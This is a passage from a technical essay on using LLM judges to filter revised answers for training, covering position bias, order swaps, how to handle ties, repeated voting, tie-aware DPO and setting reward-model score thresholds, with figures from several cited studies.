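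Some of these reversals would have happened without a swap. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts, GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15% of its forced-choice verdicts, compared with 21% to 26% when they swapped the answers. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts on identical prompts but about 46% after a swap, so the order caused nearly all of its reversals.

One remedy is to let the judge answer "Equal", but on its own this had mixed results. In seven of the eight combinations, it reduced the share of pairs in which the same slot won both times. But the judges often said "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. If those cases also count as disagreements, the option increased disagreement in six of the eight combinations. DeepSeek-V3.1 said "Equal" on only one of its 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because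 offering the option changed which summary it chose.

Letting the judge answer "Equal" worked better when combined with written reflection. The judge first described the strengths and weaknesses of each summary separately, without naming a winner. Then, with those notes in the prompt, it compared the two summaries on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency.

| Judge and layout | Disagreement, forced choice | Disagreement, Equal option only | Disagreement, Equal and reflection | Same winner twice, Equal and reflection |
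|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0% | 37.7% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9% | 42.8% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1% | 39.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6% | 57.2% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2% | 38.6% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
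| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7% | 30.8% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The first two columns of figures count one overall verdict per pair, and the last two count a verdict on each criterion. Zarei and colleagues report that the combination cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either remedy, but that baseline was usually less consistent than asking for one overall winner. The combination did better than a simple forced choice in seven cases and worse in one.

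This consistency leaves a filter with far fewer clear winners. With both remedies, the judges said "Equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of pairs and chose the same winner twice for only 9% to 29%, compared with 47% to 76% under a simple forced choice. No people rated the summaries, so it isn't clear how many of the "Equal" verdicts were right.

With both remedies, the median disagreement was 42.7% on informativeness but 4.0% on fluency, where the judges usually called the summaries equal. They named a winner more often on informativeness, and the order still had a large effect there.

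### Similar wording and similar quality are different things

If a pipeline could predict which verdicts depend on the order of the answers, it could swap only those pairs. Two studies seem to disagree about whether such prediction is possible.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and on 200 student essays with human grades. Every judge picked the same winner in both orders more often on the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in human ratings than on the quarter with the smallest. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini did so for 96% of the pairs with the largest gaps and 66% of those with the smallest.

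Zarei and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the wording of their summaries and found almost nothing. Pairs with reversed verdicts averaged 0.876 on a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, and pairs with stable verdicts averaged 0.868. Comparing who did what to whom in each summary did not separate the two groups any better.

Both findings can hold because the studies measured different things, similarity in wording and closeness in quality. Changing "two hours" to "six hours" in the rice answer barely alters the text but makes the answer dangerous, and two answers with hardly a phrase in common can be equally good. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they could not test whether reversals were more common when the summaries were close in quality.

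Their pairs of summaries also varied too little in similarity to show much of a pattern. Both summaries in a pair described the same article at nearly the same length, so even the least similar pairs were quite similar. Similarity was still somewhat related to the verdicts. Pairs that judges called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where they named a winner both times.

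A revision pipeline has the same difficulty. It can easily measure how much the text changed, but that poorly predicts whether the judge will pick the same version when the order is swapped. The gap in quality would predict this better, but the pipeline needs the judge to estimate that gap.

Brocai and Becker argue that a judge's inconsistency on pairs of similar quality is normal and often harmless. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, the probability that answer i beats answer j is 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj)), where θi and θj are the qualities of the two answers. As the gap in quality approaches zero, this probability approaches 50%, so even a good judge will often contradict itself. They found that judges that were more consistent on pairs with large gaps tended to reproduce the human ranking better (correlation 0.90). The correlation for consistency on all pairs was weaker (0.56)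 and could be due to chance.

But this argument is about ranking, where each text is compared many times and the errors on close pairs average out. A revision filter usually compares each revision only with its original. A wrong choice between two nearly equal answers still does little harm, but if the answers always appear in the same order, the same kind of wrong choice can recur across the whole training set.

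### What each remedy costs

The table returns to the 1,000 pairs, with 100 hidden improvements and 100 hidden regressions among the 300 that the judge can't decide.

| Remedy | Judge calls | Improvements lost | Regressions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1,000 | About 50 | About 50 |
| Revision always in the disfavoured slot | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Order swap, two wins required | 1,420 to 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
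| Probabilities averaged over both orders | 2,000 | About 50 or fewer | About 50 or fewer |

Randomising the order requires no extra judge calls and may be enough when the bias is small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at a time, so each position should have produced the top answer 20% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the researchers randomised the order of the answers in every call. Zheng and colleagues also describe random order as an aggressive option that can work at a large scale. It works for estimating an average win rate because the errors cancel, but a training set still contains the individual errors.

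Always putting the revision in the disfavoured slot takes equally little compute, and here it does as well as an order swap. But the developer has to know which slot is disfavoured, and that can change with the task. When GPT-5.4 mini gave contradictory verdicts in Brocai and Becker's tests, it favoured the first slot 97% of the time on school texts and 3% of the time on essays. If the developer guesses wrong, the pipeline keeps all 300 undecided revisions. A judge with a very strong bias would also reject revisions that are clearly better.

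An order swap works without this knowledge. It needs fewer than two calls per pair if the pipeline stops as soon as the revision loses, since a second verdict can't change the outcome. If the first call puts the revision in the disfavoured slot, 420 revisions need a second call, for a total of 1,420 calls. If the first call puts it in the favoured slot, 720 do, for a total of 1,720. But when the pipeline stops after one call, the results don't show whether the revision would also have lost in the other order or whether the two verdicts would have contradicted each other.

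Requiring agreement across orders seems to select better verdicts. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports a test in which a model chose among several images for each prompt. The model's advantage over random choice was 0.047 across all prompts and 0.123 on the 46% where it chose the same image in every order. But those prompts may have had the most obvious winners, so the larger advantage does not mean that the judge became better at hard choices.

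The last remedy averages the probability that the judge gives the revision in each order. This can keep revisions that an order swap would reject. If the judge gives the revision 90% when it comes second and 45% when it comes first, the verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 67.5%. However, the average is rarely exactly 50%, so a pipeline that keeps everything above 50% will accept many revisions by a tiny margin when the judge is effectively undecided. If those margins are just noise, averaging is no better than judging once in a random order, and it takes twice as many judge calls.

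A higher cutoff would exclude slight preferences, but its effect depends on how biased the judge is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders correctly puts equally good answers at 50%, but makes the judge look less sensitive to differences in quality. Near 50%, sensitivity is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and second slots when the answers are equally good. A judge that picks the first slot 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so it keeps only 36% of its sensitivity. If it would give a revision 73% without any bias, its average over the two orders is about 60%. A 65% cutoff would therefore reject a revision that it would accept if the judge were unbiased. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this shrinkage if the slot adds a constant amount to the log-odds,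 as in the model from *BayesJudge*.

Both two-call methods also need two readable verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests 18 judges, first using one order and then averaging both orders. One of them, Qwen3.6, became less accurate with averaging because some of its outputs in the swapped order were invalid, so it lost 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the first order. A pipeline can avoid such losses by repeating a failed call before rejecting the revision.

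## What should happen when the judge sees no clear difference?

After an order swap, the revision may win in one position and lose in the other, leaving no winner. Some pipelines record this as a *tie*, as they do when a judge calls two answers equal or gives them the same score. These results are evidence of different things, so a developer who treats them alike may discard useful revisions or keep harmful ones.

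### What each kind of tie is evidence of

A verdict of "equal" is the most direct evidence that two answers are close in quality. The evidence is stronger if the judge gives the same verdict when the answers are shown in the opposite order, since the judges Zarei and colleagues tested often said "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. But even a consistent "equal" doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

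A tie may also depend more on the question than on the writers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines three datasets from arenas, where people compare two models' answers and vote. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes and were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy or highly objective questions. Ratings that ignored the draws predicted later votes slightly better, so a draw was poor evidence that two models were equally strong. For example, a weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of France. In a revision pipeline, a tie on such a question may only mean that the original had nothing to fix.

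Contradictory verdicts after the answers are swapped are evidence about the judge. In the log-odds model from *BayesJudge*, a is the judge's preference between the answers and b is the effect of their positions. The more likely verdict changes with the order whenever b is larger than a in absolute value. Suppose position alone would give one of two equal answers a 90% chance of winning. The judge will then tend to contradict itself on every pair where, without position bias, it would choose its preferred answer less than 90% of the time. Many of those pairs have a real difference in quality.

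Equal scores mainly reflect how coarse the scale is. On a five-point scale, a good answer and a slightly better one may both get a 4. A finer scale doesn't help if the judge uses only a few of its values. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports on a judge that could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs, while only 16.1% were tied in the reference labels.

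### How often should a judge declare a tie?

The Bradley–Terry model has no ties, so it can't describe a judge that is allowed to say "equal". Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the model to include ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies both extensions to language models. Let d be the revision's quality minus the original's, on the Bradley–Terry scale, and let ν be a number that controls how often the judge declares a tie.

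| Model | Probability that the revision wins | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1 / (1 + νe^−d) | (ν² − 1) / [(1 + νe^−d)(1 + νe^d)] |
| Davidson | e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν) | 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν) |

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than a threshold, ln ν. If the answers are equally good, ν = 3 gives a tie with probability (9 − 1) / (4 × 4) = 1/2, and each answer wins a quarter of the time. Davidson's model gives the same result for equal answers when its own ν is 2.

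If the revision is better by d = ln 3, or about 1.1, a judge that had to choose would prefer it 75% of the time.

| Model | Revision wins | Tie | Original wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 40% | 46% | 13% |

Davidson's model keeps the ratio of wins to losses at three to one, as in Bradley–Terry. The ratio rises to five to one in the Rao–Kupper model because ties replace a larger share of wrong verdicts than of right ones.

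Under the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, a pipeline that rejects tied revisions keeps 50% of improvements of this size and 10% of equally large regressions. A pipeline that accepts them keeps 90% of the improvements but also 50% of the regressions. Accepting ties therefore makes more sense when regressions are rare.

A developer can estimate ν by showing the judge pairs that people consider equal. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the tie rate on such pairs is (ν − 1) / (ν + 1), so a judge that calls 80% of them equal has ν = 9.

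### From a tie to the training set

In the earlier example, the revision won 420 of 1,000 pairs and lost 280, and the judge could not decide the other 300. Suppose the pipeline treats those 300 as ties and trains on the original whenever the revision loses.

| What the pipeline does after a tie | Revisions | Originals | Prompts in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |
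| Keeps the revision | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Drops the prompt | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Judges again | 420 to 720 | 280 to 580 | 1,000 if every tie ends in a choice |

If the ties include as many undetected improvements as regressions of the same size, keeping the original and keeping the revision give the same average quality but produce different training sets.

In many ties, the revision is likely to be a near copy of the original. A reviser that finds little wrong with the rice answer might only change "throw it out" to "it is important to discard it". The judge rates the two answers equal, and if the pipeline keeps the revision, the new phrase enters the training set. One such example has little effect, but a reviser tends to make the same changes everywhere, so the trained model can pick up its stock phrases and closing caveats even though the judge never preferred them. Over several rounds,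 the style can keep moving in the same direction.

Keeping the original after a tie prevents this drift, but it favours large rewrites. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 revisions are small edits, which account for 240 of the ties, 100 of the wins and 60 of the losses. Small edits then make up 47% of the kept revisions if ties go to the revision (340 of 720), but only 24% if ties go to the original (100 of 420). The policy may therefore discard an important one-word correction, such as changing "six hours" to "two hours". If the developer also trains the reviser on its accepted revisions, the reviser may learn to make conspicuous changes.

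The strength of this effect depends on how closely ties are related to the size of the edit. Zarei and colleagues' results suggest some link, since the pairs their judges called equal in both orders were more similar in meaning than the pairs with a consistent winner. Pairs whose verdict reversed when the order was swapped hardly differed from the rest in similarity. However, their summaries all varied within a narrow range, whereas a revision pipeline will produce both near copies and complete rewrites.

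Dropping the prompt avoids both problems with style but changes the mix of questions. If ties are more common on easy factual questions, as in the arena data, the set will contain fewer of those questions. The loss may be small, because the model may already answer them well. But ties also include prompts where both answers are bad, and these are often the prompts on which the developer most wants the model to improve.

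### Judging again can turn ties into coin flips

A developer might instead send each tie back to the judge. This is risky if the pipeline repeats the comparison until one answer wins. The earlier judge picks the second slot 80% of the time when it can't tell the answers apart. With a single order swap, the pipeline keeps 48 of the 300 undecided revisions on average, and the judge contradicts itself on 68% of the pairs. If the pipeline repeats every contradictory swap until it gets a winner, each side wins half the time, so it keeps about 150. The extra calls add no information about quality and remove the swap's protection against keeping undecided revisions.

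Fixing the number of votes in advance is safer. Repeated voting works best when a single vote is already fairly reliable. If a judge picks the revision with probability 0.8 on each independent vote, a majority of 11 votes favours the revision 99% of the time. At a probability of 0.6, the majority favours it only 75% of the time, and at 0.5, adding votes doesn't help.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how quickly repeated votes settle on 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing, mathematics and ethics. Each task had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and could answer "tie". They also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

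On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same task. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight tasks above 20%. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning task where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was "tie". The most common verdict can have less than half the votes because there are three possible verdicts, though Yagubyan describes this result as worse than an even split.

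Yagubyan tested how many votes a judge needs by drawing smaller samples from the 50 votes and checking how often their majority matched the full result. One vote matched 86.6% of the time. On average, three votes were enough for about 90% agreement and 11 for 95%. But for the 15 tasks where at least 10% of the verdicts went against the majority, 90% agreement took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. Agreement with the 50-vote result measures only consistency, since a biased judge can converge on the wrong answer.

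The scores were a much weaker basis for picking a winner. The two answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points between repeats, so the difference between two single scores would vary by about 0.85. Yagubyan argues that comparisons can produce a winner even when the difference is negligible. That may be right, but the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to separate them. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the comparisons reflected real differences that the scores missed.

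### What random order does to these figures

Because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers in each trial, the 13.6% combines random variation with position bias. A judge that always picked the first slot would appear to switch answers about half the time. At temperature 0, the least random setting, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one task stayed at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small computational differences between calls. If those trials also used random order, a fixed preference for one slot would also produce the 50% on that task.

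The study's figures for position bias are also hard to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%), which Yagubyan reports as a preference for the first answer shown. But the paper uses "A" both for the first answer shown and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini. On one reasoning task, both judges chose B in all 50 trials, and on two knowledge tasks both chose A in all 50. If the letters meant positions, both judges ignored the content of the answers and always chose the second position on the reasoning task and the first on the knowledge tasks. The letters probably referred to the models' answers instead. If so, the 72% reflects how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers to GPT-4o's and doesn't measure position bias.

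The study is also limited because it includes few tasks, both judges come from OpenAI, and the answers were deliberately close in quality. That closeness makes the results less typical of judging in general but more relevant to revisions.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested judges from other companies ten times on each comparison at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. On the comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at all, it did so about 40% of the time. In a pilot, reversing the order of the answers barely affected the rate of changes (2.86% and 2.89%), so these figures reflect variation between identical calls. Most of the pairs were probably easier to judge than Yagubyan's, because one answer always came from an old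 version of GPT-4.

A repeatable verdict can still depend on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest judge here, but its verdict depended on the order in 908 of the comparisons in *BayesJudge*. Asking such a judge 11 times in the same order would produce the same verdict each time.

Splitting the votes evenly between the two orders solves this but can create more ties. Suppose a judge picks the revision 90% of the time when it comes second and 40% of the time when it comes first. With two votes in each order, the revision gets at least three of the four votes 55% of the time, ties 38% of the time and loses 7% of the time. If a lower temperature makes the judge always give its likelier verdict, the revision wins both votes when it comes second and loses both when it comes first, so every comparison ends in a tie even though the judge favours the revision overall.

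Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* that lowering the temperature did produce more of these ties with one judge, Qwen3.6-27B. With the same votes, settling the ties by a coin flip instead of counting them as abstentions changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

### Using the probabilities behind a tie

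A judge's probabilities show whether it is nearly certain or only slightly prefers one version, which a single verdict or whole-number score cannot show. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to address two kinds of inconsistency.

A judge's scores can conflict with its comparisons. On a five-point scale, the two disagreed on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. These figures include pairs that received equal scores but had a clear winner in the comparison. Such a conflict may not be an error if the comparison picks up a difference too small for the scale.

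The other is a failure of *transitivity*: if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Ties should carry over in the same way. Wang and colleagues found at least one violation in 7.2% of groups of four answers with Llama-3.1-70B as judge, 11.7% with GPT-4o and 32.4% with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. In most violations, the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. Their baseline recorded a tie when swapping the order of two answers produced contradictory verdicts, so some of these ties may reflect position bias.

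To replace those ties, they add the judge's probabilities from both orders, as in the averaging described earlier but with a tie as a third outcome. Suppose the judge gives the revision 0.60, the original 0.25 and a tie 0.15 when the revision comes second, and 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 when it comes first. The verdicts contradict each other, but the revision wins with a total of 0.95, against 0.70 for the original and 0.35 for a tie.

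This reduced the share of groups with a violation to 1.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, 2.8% for GPT-4o and 8.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy, measured by agreement with human-checked labels, improved less, rising from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A method that declares fewer ties will have fewer contradictions among ties, whether or not it picks the right winners.

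Wang and colleagues use a 100-point scale and average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns it. If a judge puts 62% on a score of 3 and 38% on a score of 4, the usual method records a 3, while the weighted average is 3.38. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

Continuous numbers are rarely identical, so the method also has a tolerance, δ. A pair is tied if the gap between the two scores, or between the two most likely outcomes, is at most δ. In the example above, the revision leads by 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.3 would make the pair a tie again. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0 by default but recommend a small positive value. The developer still has to decide how large a difference should count and what the pipeline should do with ties.

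### A chain of winning revisions can end below its start

Some pipelines revise an answer several times and compare each version only with the one before it. The last version can be worse than the original even if every revision won its comparison.

This can happen when a judge weighs several qualities at once. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and three versions of an answer have these ranks, where 3 is best.

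| Version | Safety | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| First revision | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second revision | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first revision beats the original on coverage and clarity. The second beats the first on safety and clarity. But the original beats the second revision on safety and coverage, even though each revision beat the version before it.

Cycles like this seem to be uncommon when the pipeline requires a win in both orders. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries where the judge picked a consistent winner in every pair, and at most 1.7% of these sets formed a cycle. For some judges, though, fewer than 165 of the 800 sets qualified, because position bias left the rest without a consistent winner in every pair. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer transitivity violations for GPT-4o than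 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict made pairwise rankings more accurate but less transitive.

Ordinary judging errors can also lower quality without any cycle. After a few rounds there may be little left to improve, so most new revisions could be regressions. If 30% of revisions are improvements, 70% are regressions and the judge is right 65% of the time, the pipeline accepts improvements in 19.5% of rounds and regressions in 24.5%, so more than half of the accepted revisions make the answer worse. A consistent bias can also lower quality. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, but each accepted answer will be longer than the last, whether or not it is better.

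Accepting ties makes this decline harder to notice. "Refrigerate cooked rice within two hours" might become "within about two hours", then "within a few hours", then "within several hours". A judge could rate each version equal to the one before it, even though the last is unsafe. Comparing scores with a tolerance has the same weakness. If the tolerance δ is 0.3, a score of 4.4 ties with 4.2, and 4.2 ties with 4.0, even though 4.4 and 4.0 differ by 0.4.

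Comparing the final version directly with the original catches many of these failures and requires only one more comparison, run in both orders. It won't catch a bias that affects every comparison, such as a preference for longer versions.

### Training on pairs that include ties

A pipeline can also train on the two answers as a pair. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, fine-tunes a model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. If the judge sees no clear difference between a revision and its original, training on the pair with standard DPO still requires labelling one of them as rejected.

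*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is a problem. Let μ be how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. DPO's update has the weight βσ(−μ), where β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This weight is always positive, so even when μ is 0, as it should be for two equally good answers, DPO makes one answer more probable and the other less. Developers often avoid this by discarding close pairs, and Chen, Yang and colleagues note that this was done for the Llama 3 models.

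Both papers replace Bradley–Terry with a model that allows ties. For a tied pair, the new training loss pulls μ towards 0 whether μ is positive or negative, so the model learns to treat the two answers alike.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation. For the translation data, they generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them automatically, and used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to standard DPO made the results worse. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, trained with the ties included, performed about as well as standard DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the starting model. They were also better at recognising ties. At one setting, the Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 71.7% of tied translation pairs, compared with 33.1% for DPO trained only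 on clear pairs.

Guo, Yin and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper form with ln ν = 0.5, which gives two equally good answers about a 24% chance of a tie. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, varying the share that GPT-4 had scored as equal from 0% to 30%. Their method beat DPO at every proportion of ties, averaged over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With Mistral-7B and 20% ties, their method averaged 71.2% and DPO averaged 70.8%.

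It is unclear how much of this came from learning from ties. The method also beat DPO when the data contained no ties, by 71.0% to 66.2% with Mistral-7B, because it also changes how the model learns from clear pairs. With Llama 3-8B, the best average was 71.13%, barely above the 71.06% before preference training. In a test of how well Mistral-7B predicted preferences, adding ties lowered its accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4% on data scored by GPT-4 but raised it from 76.8% to 78.5% on human votes. Equal scores from a model may be a less reliable sign of equal quality than a tie declared by a person.

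*Beyond Pairs* (2026) extends the idea to more than two answers by grouping tied answers and training only on preferences between groups. A pipeline with an original and several revisions could use such a method to learn from the clear differences without ranking the near copies.

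## How should a fixed score threshold be set?

The threshold rule doesn't compare the revision with the original, so it has no ties to settle. But its threshold, τ, should represent the same quality on every prompt. An 8 for the rice answer should mean about as much as an 8 for a poem or a piece of code. Neither reward models nor prompted judges can be relied on to score this consistently, so the developer has to check which revisions a given τ accepts.

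### A reward model's scores have no fixed zero

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the training loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the same function as in DPO's update. The loss falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. Now add an amount c(x), which depends only on the prompt, to every score. The new lead is

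[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The added amount c cancels, so the loss is the same for any c. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this result as a formal proposition.

Suppose a bad, an adequate and an excellent answer to the rice question score −1, 1 and 3. The same reward model might give bad, adequate and excellent birthday poems 2, 4 and 6. Both sets of scores fit the training data equally well. With τ = 2, the pipeline would accept only the excellent rice answer but all three poems.

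The usual tests of reward models can't detect this problem. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, adding c(x) also leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, so a model can choose the better of two answers every time and still be useless with a single threshold.

In practice, c(x) isn't completely arbitrary, because the same network scores answers to every prompt. If it learns from many prompts that dangerous advice loses comparisons, it may give dangerous advice a low score on a new prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a suitable network with enough comparisons recovers the true reward up to an additive constant, if the reward varies smoothly with a numerical representation of the prompt and answer. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs in the training data, so comparisons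 within prompts alone don't fix one prompt's score level relative to another's.

Comparing answers to different prompts would help determine c(x), since c(x₁) and c(x₂) don't cancel. Sun and colleagues tried this with 40,000 comparisons, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators and adding more errors when two answers were close in quality. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers than those trained on comparisons within prompts.

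The advantage was large when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. They attribute the advantage to larger quality gaps, which make the labels more reliable. The test only required choosing among answers to one prompt, so it doesn't show that a fixed τ would work better. People may also find it hard to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and an answer about rice.

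Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far scores shift between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a set of answers with human ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six reward models, but essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. The training loss can't be the only cause, because three of the six models had learned from ratings of single answers. For two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the shares were 46% and 50%.

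The scores were still useful for filtering. On the older HelpSteer dataset, human raters did find that some prompts had better answers than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores, regardless of prompt. Those answers had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

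### Ways to put prompts on one scale

One repair is to subtract a baseline for each prompt. The pipeline samples several other answers to the prompt, scores them, and subtracts their average from the revision's score, which cancels any c(x). In the earlier example, the averages are 1 for rice and 4 for poems, so the three levels become −2, 0 and 2 on both prompts.

The subtraction also removes real differences in quality. If every sampled answer about rice is dangerous, the baseline is low, and a slightly less dangerous revision gets a good score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this loss outweighed the benefit on HelpSteer. When they subtracted the average score of 12 reference answers per prompt, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The newly selected answers had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, while those they replaced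 averaged 3.15 to 3.31. The two Claude judges also selected worse answers after the subtraction.

Those results come from a dataset where answer quality varied with the prompt. On a dataset like HelpSteer2, where quality hardly varied with the prompt, a baseline would have less useful information to remove. In a small preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on the two selections and found no difference between the models, so it isn't clear how much the loss matters for training.

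The threshold can also be a percentile. For example, a pipeline could sample 20 answers to the prompt and keep the revision only if it outscores at least 16 of them. This works even if the reward model stretches or compresses the scale on some prompts, because only the ranking matters. It requires generating and scoring 20 more answers per prompt, though those answers can also be candidates for training.

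Setting the threshold from a baseline or percentile makes the rule relative again, because the revision has to beat what the model usually writes rather than beat its original. A bad revision can then pass on a prompt the model usually answers badly, so a developer who chose the threshold rule to guarantee a minimum quality loses that guarantee. A good revision can also fail on a prompt where the model's answers are usually excellent.

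A reward model needs training data that contains an absolute standard in order to learn one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers. One version learned both the differences within each group and the group's average rating, while another learned only the differences. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, when each version kept its top 30% of answers across prompts, the first version's selections were rated 0.12 points higher. The second version was slightly better at picking the winner of a pair, at 76.1% against 75.3%.

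*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. For a pair of answers, training raises the probability that a grade drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = Σₛ p(s | x, y⁺) × Σₜ₍ₜ<ₛ₎ p(t | x, y⁻).

This still uses only comparisons, so the researchers added the labels "bad" (grades 1–3), "normal" (4–6) and "good" (7–9). Training then moves probability towards the labelled range as well as separating the two answers. The method can mix labelled pairs with unlabelled ones.

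The labels made the scores more trustworthy. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after training on preferences, and 5.2% after training with the quality labels too. On 100 answers that experts considered clearly good and 100 clearly bad, the final model mostly scored the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. This result is encouraging but limited, because clear cases are easy to separate and a filter makes most of its errors on answers near the threshold. The labels also lowered accuracy on some benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to noise in the labels, which came largely from AI.

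### What an 8 from a prompted judge means

A prompted judge has an advantage over a reward model because its prompt can define each grade, but the grades often bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. On a ten-point scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, and the rejected answers averaged only slightly lower. Two of the stronger judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

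With scores like these, a small change in τ can have a large effect. If most revisions get an 8, raising τ from 8 to 9 changes the outcome from accepting most revisions to rejecting most of them. A finer scale helps a little. When Llama 3 70B scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, the share of ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which it scored the rejected answer higher rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

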